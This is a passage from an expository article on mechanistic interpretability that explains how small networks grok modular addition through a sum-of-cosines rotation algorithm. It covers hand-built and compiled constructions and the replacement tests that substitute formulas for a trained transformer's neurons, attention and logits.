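# Testing an explanation of a grokked network by replacing its parts with hand-built ones

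## Grokking, modular addition and the idea of a replacement test

A replacement test checks an explanation of how a neural network computes its answers. A researcher builds a part of the network from the explanation, replaces the corresponding trained part with it, and measures what changes. If the explanation is right, little should change. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside trained networks. It requires an explanation exact enough to build from, which exists for few networks. Small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a third are among those few, and most of the evidence on replacement tests comes from them.

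### The task and the network

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The answer to a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 113, the inputs and the answer each range from 0 to 112, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs.

Much of the later work goes back to a one-layer transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for this modulus and then analyzed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. This encoding doesn't place 5 any closer to 6 than to 90, so the network has to learn any arithmetic during training.

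The embedding, a matrix of weights, turns each one-hot vector into a list of 128 numbers. Because a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix, the embedding works as a lookup table and can represent any function of a single input. Four attention heads then each combine information from a and b and add the result to the position of the equals sign, where the answer will appear. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer that follows has 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers at the equals sign and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Output weights combine the neurons' values into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

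Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The loss here is cross-entropy, which falls as the right answer's logit rises further above the others, so a correct prediction with a narrow margin still has a considerable loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only where that keeps the loss lower.

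### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table of an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. In their most dramatic case, division with half the table for training, the network came close to perfect accuracy on its training examples in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to do as well on unseen examples. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

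The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 shows the same pattern on a shorter timescale. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A network that had only memorized its training examples could not answer the other 8,900 or so questions, so by then this one must have learned some rule.

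Weight decay strongly affects the change. It more than halved the data Power and colleagues needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. It is not strictly necessary, though, because the million-step example used none. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) mapped how the outcome depends on weight decay in a simpler task. With too little, the network only memorises. With more, it generalises late, with more still it generalises straight away, and with too much it learns nothing.

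*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports that 297 of 356 completed runs on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 grokked. Nearly all runs with weight decay of 1 or more grokked, but under 60% of those at 0.1 did. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), all ten tuned runs on addition modulo 97 grokked, but none of five runs with a narrower four-layer network under other settings did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that changing only the number of processor threads switched the outcome between grokking and not grokking for 49 of 300 random seeds in a tiny transformer, with no detectable shift in the overall rate.

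### Addition as rotation

The rule that Nanda and colleagues found in their grokked network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It has three steps.

First, the network maps each number a to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting from 0 to p goes round the circle exactly k times, so a and a + p share a position and the "mod p" part of the task needs no separate step. The embedding stores each angle as two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

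Second, the angles add. The network needs the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and school trigonometry gives them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This is the difficult step for a network, because weight matrices can only scale and add, and these formulas require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Only attention and the ReLU neurons can do anything like multiplication, and together they approximate the products.

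Third, every candidate answer c gets a score, cos(w(a + b − c)). The same trigonometry splits it up:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can store them and the step is one matrix multiplication. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a prime p and any k from 1 to p − 1, that happens only when c is the remainder of a + b divided by p.

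Take p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1. One step on the circle is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, their sines −0.59 and −0.95. The first formula gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81 and the second gives 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of the number 2. The scores are then:

| Candidate answer c | Angle between a + b and c | Score |
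|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, as it should be, and it leads its nearest rivals by a comfortable 0.69.

With p = 113, the lead nearly disappears. Neighbours on the circle are only 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.9985, so the right answer is ahead by about 0.0015. Changing k does not help because 113 is prime, so a different k only reorders the numbers around the circle, and some wrong answer is always next to the right one. At k = 14, the answer that is off by 8 is next to it, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

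In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would still get all 12,769 questions right, because the correct answer would still have the highest score. But a low loss requires a larger lead over the other answers. Raising the lead from 0.0015 to 10 would require the weights to magnify the wave about 6,500 times, and weight decay heavily penalizes such large weights. Pearce and colleagues say this is why networks add up waves of several frequencies, which lowers the loss without large weights.

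The waves agree at the right answer and disagree elsewhere. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so in the sum it drops to almost nothing. An answer that is off by 16 does well at both (0.994 and 0.961), and it takes a third frequency, 52, to pull it down. The 113-modulus transformer uses five such key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Added at equal strength they give the right answer a score of 5 and its best rival about 2.6, and magnifying the sum four times is then enough for a lead of nearly 10. The full formula for the logits is a weighted sum,

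logit(c) ≈ Σ Aₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

with one strength Aₖ for each key frequency.

Other random seeds of the same network ended with three or four key frequencies instead of these five, and with different ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) derives the same sum-of-cosines formula for a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. This fits an observation by Power and colleagues that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed.

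### Putting a formula in place of a part

An algorithm can give the right answers without describing what a particular network does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite convincing explanations that later proved false. One check they recommend is to use an explanation to build replacement parts for the original network, which should be possible if the explanation is sufficient. Their example is a set of hand-made curve detectors in an image network.

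The component under test can be any replaceable part of the network, such as a weight matrix, a neuron, an attention head, a layer or the output. The researcher replaces it with a hand-built formula, set of weights or program that comes from the explanation and not from training on the task. The researcher then compares the altered network with the original on accuracy, loss or agreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. Agreement is the stricter test when the original makes mistakes, because a faithful replacement should reproduce those too.

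Three older methods also examine components. To see how they differ, suppose someone explains one neuron in the MLP layer as a particular combination of waves at frequency 14.

Ablation removes the neuron's contribution. Common methods include setting its value to zero or to its average over a dataset (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). If accuracy collapses, the network needs the neuron. But accuracy would also collapse if the neuron carried a different wave, so the result is weak evidence for the proposed formula.

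*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations (the values that components produce on a given input) with ones saved while the network processed a different input. Here that might mean running 3 + 4 with the neuron's value from 10 + 20. Cirillo and colleagues used activation patching on a transformer that classifies sounds. They saved the output of its first MLP layer on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and inserted it while the network processed a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction switched. This is good evidence about where the information travels, but the test requires no theory of how the layer computes its output, because the network itself produced the inserted value.

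In probing, the researcher leaves the network unchanged and trains a small separate model to predict some quantity, such as cos(w(a + b)), from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the quantity. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success cannot show that the network uses that information.

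In a replacement test, the researcher uses the proposed formula to calculate the neuron's value from a and b, then substitutes it for the original value. If the formula is wrong, the later parts of the network receive wrong values on question after question, so the error is likely to show in the network's answers. The test therefore gives evidence about what a component computes, while ablation and patching mainly give evidence about whether and where it matters. The literature does not always make this distinction. In 2023, for example, Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas and classed the experiment under ablations. A replacement test also needs to be paired with ablation, because if setting a component to zero does no harm, almost any replacement for it will pass. Passing is informative only when the network depends on the component.

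Modular addition suits the test unusually well. The explanation is already a formula, so researchers don't have to translate a loose description such as "this neuron responds to curves" into numbers, which would leave it unclear whether a failure came from the idea or the translation. They can also test a replacement on all 12,769 possible input pairs, whereas they can test an image or language network only on a sample of its inputs. The networks take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat an experiment over many seeds. Sharkey and colleagues count the modular-addition transformer among the field's "model organisms", like the fruit fly in biology, but they warn that methods developed on toy networks may fail on realistic ones.

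Even here, the explanation gives the form of the waves but not which frequencies a given network will use or how strong each will be. A researcher who builds a replacement for a trained part usually has to take those values from the trained network. The more of these fitted constants a replacement contains, the less of its success can be attributed to the explanation.

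## Building a network for modular addition without training

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for every weight of a network that adds modulo p. The network is simpler than the transformer described earlier, with no attention and no embedding. Its input is the one-hot vector for a followed by the one-hot vector for b, which feeds a hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron adds its weight for a to its weight for b, squares the sum and passes the result through output weights to the p logits. With p = 97 and N = 256, the formula determines all 74,496 weights once each neuron has a frequency and two phases.

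### Cosine weights and squared activations

Take one neuron with frequency k, and write w = 2πk/p as before. Gromov draws two phases for it at random, α and β, and sets its weights to

- cos(wa + α) for the first input a,
- cos(wb + β) for the second input b,
- cos(wc + α + β) for the possible answer c.

The two input phases are free, but the output phase has to be their sum.

Squaring supplies the multiplication that weight matrices cannot perform. With x = wa + α and y = wb + β, the neuron's value is

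(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos(2x) + ½cos(2y) + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The useful term is cos(x + y), because it depends on a + b. The other four are by-products. The output weight then multiplies all five terms by cos(wc + α + β). A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so the neuron adds nine waves to the logit for c:

| Wave | Height | Phase left over |
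|---|---|---|
| cos(w(a + b − c)) | ½ | none |
| cos(w(a + b + c)) | ½ | 2α + 2β |
| cos(w(a − b − c)) | ½ | −2β |
| cos(w(a − b + c)) | ½ | 2α |
| cos(w(2a − c)) | ¼ | α − β |
| cos(w(2a + c)) | ¼ | 3α + β |
| cos(w(2b − c)) | ¼ | β − α |
| cos(w(2b + c)) | ¼ | α + 3β |
| cos(wc) | 1 | α + β |

The first row is the score from the rotation algorithm. It is the only wave with no phase shift left, because the output weight cancels the shift of α + β from the inputs. Every other wave keeps a shift that depends on the random phases, so it is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it.

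At the right answer, each neuron adds ½ to the first row's sum, so N neurons give N/2. The leftover waves point in random directions and largely cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √N and becomes negligible by comparison in a wide enough network.

This leaves the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the frequencies. The earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5 shows why this sum singles out one answer. The answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81 at frequency 1, and 0.31, −0.81, 1, −0.81 and 0.31 at frequency 2. The totals are 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. For any odd p, prime or not, frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 add up to (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and to −½ at every other, because for a wrong answer the angles spread evenly round the circle. For p = 97, the totals are 48 and −½.

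There are only 49 different frequencies for p = 97, counting 0, because frequencies k and p − k produce the same wave. Widening the network therefore only adds copies of each frequency with different random phases, which improves the cancellation.

Nothing in this construction comes from a trained network. It uses every frequency and random phases, so it contains no fitted constants.

The same method works for some other operations. For a² + b² mod p, Gromov replaces a and b in the input waves with their squares and again gets 100% accuracy. For (a + b)², the output wave must use the square root of c, and most squares modulo a prime have two roots. The formula handles only one root, so the built network gets about half the questions right. A trained network represents both roots. Gromov found no formula for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one, along with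 a formula for adding many terms, and reports that trained networks reach similar weights on both tasks.

### Three constructions for ReLU networks

The algebra above depends on squaring, but most trained networks use ReLU, which does not expand into a few waves. Gromov tried the same weights with ReLU and other activation functions. The networks still reached 100% accuracy, though they needed more neurons, and Gromov had no proof of why they worked.

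Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, gives a proof for ReLU and adds two variants of the construction. The variants use square waves, which are +1 wherever the cosine is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The idea came from trained ReLU networks, whose input weights turned out to look like square waves. Swaroop compared

- cosine to cosine, which is Gromov's construction, with cosine waves in the input and output weights,
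- square to cosine, with square waves in the input weights only,
- square to square, with square waves in both.

All three use random input phases and an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases. Swaroop set the biases (constants that a neuron adds to its input) to zero because they were close to zero in trained networks. The networks added modulo 97, where guessing would get about 1% right. The accuracies below are averages over 40 random seeds, and the last column shows cosine weights with squared activations for comparison.

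| Neurons | Cosine to cosine | Square to cosine | Square to square | Cosine to cosine, squared activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 19.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 33.1% | 95.6% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 65.1% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

With ReLU, the square-to-cosine combination does best at every width. With squared activations, cosine input weights do best. Swaroop suggests that this is why training pushes ReLU networks towards square waves. That is plausible, but the comparison only shows that square waves help when the phases are random, and the gain is small at 256 neurons.

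To see why all three work, let A = wa + α and B = wb + β. The phases α and β are random, so A and B are independent random angles for any a and b. The output weight for answer c is a wave at the angle A + B + Δ, where Δ = w(c − a − b). For the right answer, Δ is a whole number of turns, so it drops out. The next step is to calculate how much one neuron adds to the right answer's logit on average.

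Square to cosine is the easiest case. The neuron's input is the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, so it is 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU lets through only the 2. That happens when A and B both lie within 90° of zero, which has a probability of ¼. Within that range the average of cos A is 2/π, and the average of sin A is zero. The average of cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B is therefore (2/π)² = 4/π². Altogether the neuron adds

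¼ × 2 × 4/π² = 2/π² ≈ 0.203.

For cosine to cosine, the sum of the two input waves first has to become a product: cos A + cos B = 2 cos u cos v, with u = (A + B)/2 and v = (A − B)/2. It is positive exactly when u and v both lie between −π/2 and π/2, and ReLU removes everything else. The output weight is cos(A + B) = cos(2u). Averaging over all angles gives

(1/π²) × ∫cos v dv × ∫cos u cos(2u) du = (1/π²) × 2 × ⅔ = 4/(3π²) ≈ 0.135,

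with both integrals running from −π/2 to π/2.

In square to square, the neuron is again active a quarter of the time with a value of 2. When it is active, A + B lies within 90° of zero three times out of four. The output weight is +1 in those cases and −1 in the rest, so it averages ½. The neuron therefore adds ¼ × 2 × ½ = 0.25 on average.

For a wrong answer, the averages in the two constructions with cosine output weights are multiplied by cos Δ, which sums to zero over a full set of frequencies, as it did with squared activations. Square output waves leave a remainder, which Swaroop shows is too small to matter. In all three constructions, the right answer's logit therefore grows faster with the number of neurons than any wrong answer's, and accuracy approaches 100%.

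### Why narrow networks fail

Square to square has the largest of these averages but is the least accurate at most widths, because one neuron's contribution varies widely around its average, depending on the phases it happened to get. Swaroop divides the average by the standard deviation and gets 0.299 for square to cosine, 0.281 for cosine to cosine and 0.258 for square to square. The accuracies follow the same order from 64 neurons upwards. At 16 and 32 neurons, square to square is slightly ahead of cosine to cosine, so the ratio is only a rough guide there.

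A rough calculation for cosine to cosine shows how much the noise matters. With 16 neurons, the right answer's logit averages 16 × 0.135 ≈ 2.2. The logits of the 96 wrong answers each average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 2. The highest of 96 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 5 here, so a wrong answer usually has the highest logit. With 256 neurons, the right answer's logit averages 35, while the standard deviation rises only to 8 and the highest wrong answer's logit is typically about 20.

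A very narrow network also lacks most of the frequencies. Swaroop numbers the neurons from 0 and uses each neuron's number as its frequency, so 16 neurons cover only frequencies 0 to 15. At these low frequencies, the answer next to the right one still gets about 85% of the right answer's average score. The missing frequencies seem to matter less than the noise, because Swaroop got the same results with frequencies drawn at random from the whole range.

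Squared activations are less affected. The nine waves in the table above give a ratio of about 0.49 per neuron, so a squared network should need roughly a third as many neurons as Gromov's weights with ReLU. This is consistent with the measured accuracies, which are 95.6% for 64 squared neurons, 92.2% for 192 ReLU neurons and 97.9% for 256 ReLU neurons.

The noise comes from choosing the phases at random, and a careful choice can remove it. Suppose eight squared neurons share one frequency, and their phases pair each of α = 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° with each of β = 0° and 90°. The leftover phases then cancel exactly in every row of the table except the first, so together the neurons compute 4cos(w(a + b − c)) with no error. A narrow network can therefore represent the algorithm. Random phases use its neurons inefficiently, but the phases of a trained network need not be random.

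### Weights from a compiler

We can write a formula for the weights only because the mathematics of modular addition is so simple. For other explanations, it would be convenient to write the algorithm as a program and have software turn it into weights.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for this purpose whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Each variable in RASP holds one value for every position in the input. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A program moves information between positions, as an attention head does, with a pair of operations. "Select" marks which positions each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages the values there. For example, a program can reverse a word by having each position select the one equally far from the other end and then aggregating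 the letters.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its examples include programs that count symbols, sort numbers and check whether brackets match, but not one for modular addition. The simplest such program would copy a and b to the position of the equals sign, then apply an elementwise operation that returns their modular sum.

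Tracr first traces the program into a graph that records which variables depend on which. It then lists the values each variable can take, here 0 to 112. Next, it translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. The two copying operations become attention heads, and the modular addition becomes an MLP. Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that all layers read from and add to. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

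The third step is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a grokked network. Tracr translates a function of two such inputs into a lookup table, with a first layer that encodes all possible pairs and a second that stores the answer for each. For p = 113, the table has 12,769 pairs, while the trained transformer has 512 neurons. The compiled network would answer every question correctly but contain no waves. A shorter program could use one attention head to average a and b, then look up the remainder for each of the 225 possible sums. It would also be correct, but equally unlike the trained network.

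Even a program that did use waves would not compile to weights that fit into a trained network. Tracr keeps its variables in perpendicular directions aligned with the axes of the residual stream, so that one entry might mean "a is 5" and nothing else. Nothing in training favors this layout. Transformer Circuits, an online publication on reverse-engineering transformers, offers exercises in writing attention-head weights by hand. According to its solutions, each exercise has many correct answers, because building the same rotation into both of a head's matrices gives a head that works identically. The directions a trained network uses depend partly on its random initial weights, so a part compiled without information about them would read from and write to the wrong directions.

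Space is also a problem, because the trained transformer has only 128 numbers at each position and Tracr needs 113 for each number it stores in one-hot form. Storing a, b and the answer would take 339. Tracr cannot produce layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers, but that is not an obstacle here because Nanda and colleagues left it out of their network.

Lindner and colleagues tried to compress the residual stream of their networks into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix, with all other weights frozen. A program that computes the fraction of earlier symbols equal to "x" went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the compressed network no longer followed the program. It encoded each number's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code, and its layer outputs had an average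 cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). A part changed in this way is unsuitable for a replacement test because it no longer implements the explanation being tested.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that translates compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same statistical distribution as trained weights. The method does not match these weights to the directions inside any particular trained network, which requires maps between the program's values and that network's activations.

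Lindner and colleagues proposed using Tracr for replacement tests modelled on the experiments of Nanda and colleagues. They suggested adapting the compiler to produce one part of a network instead of a whole one, but did not carry out the proposal. No published experiment appears to have put a compiled replacement into a grokked network. The closest published work is *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025), which distils RASP algorithms into pre-trained language models. This method is meant to give a model a new ability, so the resulting network cannot serve as evidence about what the model was doing before.

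### A generator that outputs weights

A second network can also be trained to generate the weights for modular addition. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a generator that takes a prime p as input and outputs all the weights of a network for (a + b) mod p. They trained the generator by running the networks it produced on addition problems and backpropagating the errors through those networks to update the generator's own weights. The trained generator can produce a network for another prime without further training. Accuracy was nearly perfect for primes used in training. For new primes, Li and colleagues report only "nontrivial generalization", which suggests that the generator had not learned a rule that holds for every p.

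One difficulty is that the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Shuffling them along with their weights changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes, yet an ordinary generator treats the two orderings as different targets. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Structure-Aware Graph Hypernetworks for Neural Program Synthesis* by representing the target network as a graph of connected neurons. Their generator did substantially better on unseen cases than earlier designs. The transformers it produced for modular addition placed numbers on circles, as grokked ones do, and Li and colleagues found a compact formula that maps p to the weights.

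The generated networks do not count as hand-built for a replacement test, because their weights come indirectly from training on the task. A formula distilled from them comes closer, but a researcher who used it would be testing a description of what the generator learned. The researcher would still have to show that this description also fits a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Built networks and trained networks

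Gromov's formula is close to what training finds in the setting it was derived for. Networks with squared activations, trained modulo 97, developed periodic weights, and their output phases were close to the sum of their input phases. But the built network's logits contain faint traces of the waves in a − b, 2a and 2b from the table of nine, which the trained network's logits lack, and the trained network's individual weights are noisier than pure cosines. Trained networks also reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons, which Gromov attributes to training's ability to tune each phase individually.

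The resemblance is weaker with ReLU. Gromov's cosine weights solve the task if the network is wide enough, but the networks Swaroop trained had input weights close to square waves, with intermediate values only where the wave changes sign. With 192 neurons, these networks answered over 99% of unseen questions correctly, while the best of the three constructions answered 94% correctly.

A transformer also differs from the formula in the frequencies it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that networks with one hidden layer and no attention use all the available frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer. For p = 113, Gromov's construction would use 56, not counting frequency 0, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five. Both networks answer nearly every question correctly, as would a compiled lookup table, but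 a formula meant to replace part of that transformer has to use the same five frequencies.

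## Replacing neurons and outputs in a grokked transformer with formulas

Nanda and colleagues found the five key frequencies of their transformer with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any function of a, for a from 0 to 112, is a sum of 113 waves: a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. Any function of a and b together is a sum of 12,769 terms, each the product of one wave in a and one in b. Any network can be described this way, but in this one, surprisingly, almost all the coefficients were close to zero. The embedding had sizeable waves at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those.

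They then replaced or filtered one component after another, left the rest of the trained network in place, and measured the loss. The unaltered network had a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷.

### Neurons as polynomials

On a given question, a neuron's value depends only on a and b. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook that repeats the analysis on the same saved network, lists its nine terms:

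- a constant,
- cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb),
- cos(wa)cos(wb), cos(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb).

Each term's coefficient is fitted to the neuron's measured values, so each neuron has nine fitted constants, plus the choice of its frequency.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, the polynomial explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's value across questions. By comparison, if a neuron's values had no wave structure, nine terms out of 12,769 would explain less than 0.1%. Balcells counts 44 of these neurons at frequency 14, 93 at 35, 145 at 41, 87 at 42 and 64 at 52.

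Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 neurons at once. The loss rose by 3%, to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. Altogether, 3,897 fitted constants had taken the place of 5.5 million neuron values. In Balcells's version the loss fell slightly, from 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷. (The starting value is probably lower because Balcells averaged over all 12,769 pairs, including the training examples.)

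The other 79 neurons kept their trained values in both experiments. They appear to be active on nearly every question, so ReLU leaves their weighted sums unchanged and they cannot help with the multiplication. They are still somewhat useful, because the loss rose to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ when Balcells left them out.

Balcells also removed the neurons of one frequency at a time, which tests whether the network depended on the neurons that passed. The loss rose to between 0.0002 (for frequency 14) and 0.024 (for frequency 52), which is 1,000 to 120,000 times its original value. So the network does use every group. These losses are still low in absolute terms, because the other four frequencies are usually enough to single out the right answer. A bad polynomial for one group would therefore raise the loss but might not change many answers.

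### A stricter version

The nine-term polynomial contains more than the rotation algorithm needs. Its four products can be regrouped into cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)), cos(w(a − b)) and sin(w(a − b)), and the algorithm uses only the first two. In a second experiment, Nanda and colleagues kept only those two waves in each neuron and removed the constant, the waves in a or b alone, and the waves in a − b. A single-frequency neuron then has two fitted constants instead of nine.

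The loss fell by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. This experiment is better evidence than the first because it has fewer fitted constants and could have failed in more ways. For example, the loss should have risen if the output weights had relied on a wave that depends only on *a*. The discarded waves resemble the by-products in Gromov's hand-built network, where random phases make them cancel, but in the trained network they did slight harm.

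Both versions are limited because the polynomial calculates the neuron's value directly from a and b, whereas a trained neuron receives only what the embedding and attention heads have produced. The experiment therefore tests what value the neuron has and whether the output weights can work with the polynomial's version of it, but not how the layer computes that value. A layer that looked up each pair in a stored table of the same values would also pass. Later work treats the layer as an approximate integral to explain how ReLU neurons come close to multiplying. Another re-test replaces whole layers with the steps of a program.

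### A straight line inside the attention heads

One of the less prominent replacements does test a step of the calculation. Each attention head at the equals sign divides its attention between a and b, and almost none (0.1% to 0.4%) goes to the equals sign itself. The share that goes to a is

σ(C[a] − C[b]),

where C[a] is a score that the head gives to the number a, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In each head, the scores follow a wave at one key frequency.

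If the sigmoid were a straight line, the share would be ½ + E(C[a] − C[b]) for some slope E, which is a sum of waves in a and b. The head multiplies this share by the information it carries from a, which also consists of waves, and so produces the products the addition formulas require, such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting line, using one fitted slope per head, and the loss fell slightly, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. The line takes the network's own scores as input, so this replacement tests how the heads compute.

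Only two of the four heads produce such products. The other two follow opposite waves at frequency 42, so their shares for a always add up to about 1. Together they pass on the waves of both numbers, which strengthens the embedding's signal. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate for this.

### Replacing the outputs

Apart from a side route discussed below, the neurons affect the logits only through a single 113 × 512 weight matrix. If the explanation is right, each column of this matrix should be a combination of cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the five key frequencies, so the matrix should respond to only ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron values. The part of the matrix that does not fit this form has less than 0.55% of the full matrix's norm.

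When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neuron values that lies along these ten directions, the loss halved to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. When they kept everything except those directions, it rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. This can happen without any systematic error, because when the scores vary independently of the right answer, confident mistakes raise the average loss more than lucky hits lower it.

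This experiment is closer to an ablation than to a replacement, because the network still computes the values along the ten directions, and the 5,120 numbers that define those directions come from its trained weights. A separate measurement connects the experiment to the explanation by showing that, along each direction, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance.

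A similar filter works on the logits. Each logit, taken over all pairs of inputs, is a sum of 12,769 terms. When Nanda and colleagues set all but the 40 terms at the key frequencies to zero, the loss fell to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The loss rose considerably when they instead removed any one key frequency, but removing any one of the other 51 frequencies did not raise it.

The most drastic replacement swaps the logits for the rotation algorithm's formula, a sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five key frequencies, each weighted by a strength Aₖ. The five strengths are the only fitted constants besides the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues chose them by least squares to match the network's 1.44 million logits. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and its loss is 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the network's.

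The low loss is weak evidence of how this network works. The formula is a correct method of modular addition, and with any positive strengths it would give the right answer to every question even if the network worked differently.

The 95% is much more informative. Suppose the network had been a lookup table that gave the right answer a high logit and every wrong answer the same low one. Its logits would contain all 56 frequencies at equal strength, so five cosines would explain only 5/56 of their variance, or about 9%. They would explain about the same share for Gromov's hand-built network, which also uses every frequency. Replacing the outputs of either network with the five cosines would still give perfect accuracy.

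### Why a replacement can beat the original

Most of these changes lowered the loss, which is odd for a test of whether the network behaves as before. The reason is how cross-entropy works. The network converts its logits into probabilities, and the loss is −ln of the probability of the right answer. When the right answer's logit is far above the others, the loss is approximately the sum of e^(−lead) over all the wrong answers, where the lead is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. With only one wrong answer, a lead of 15 gives a loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

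Now suppose the lead is 13 on half the questions and 17 on the rest. The average lead is still 15, but the average loss is almost four times as high, because most of the loss comes from the questions with the smaller lead. Anything that makes the lead uneven raises the loss, even if it increases the lead as often as it decreases it. By-products of the ReLU neurons and remnants of memorization could both have this effect, and a formula that leaves them out has a steadier lead.

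The drop in loss counts in favor of the explanation. If the explanation had missed something the network needs, removing that part should have raised the loss. But the drop also shows that the replacement is not an exact copy, which would have the network's original loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷. The five cosines describe an idealized version of the network that omits the 5% of the variance they fail to explain. A researcher can ignore that 5% when studying how the network gets its answers right, but not when trying to explain everything it computes.

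### Scoring by a very small loss

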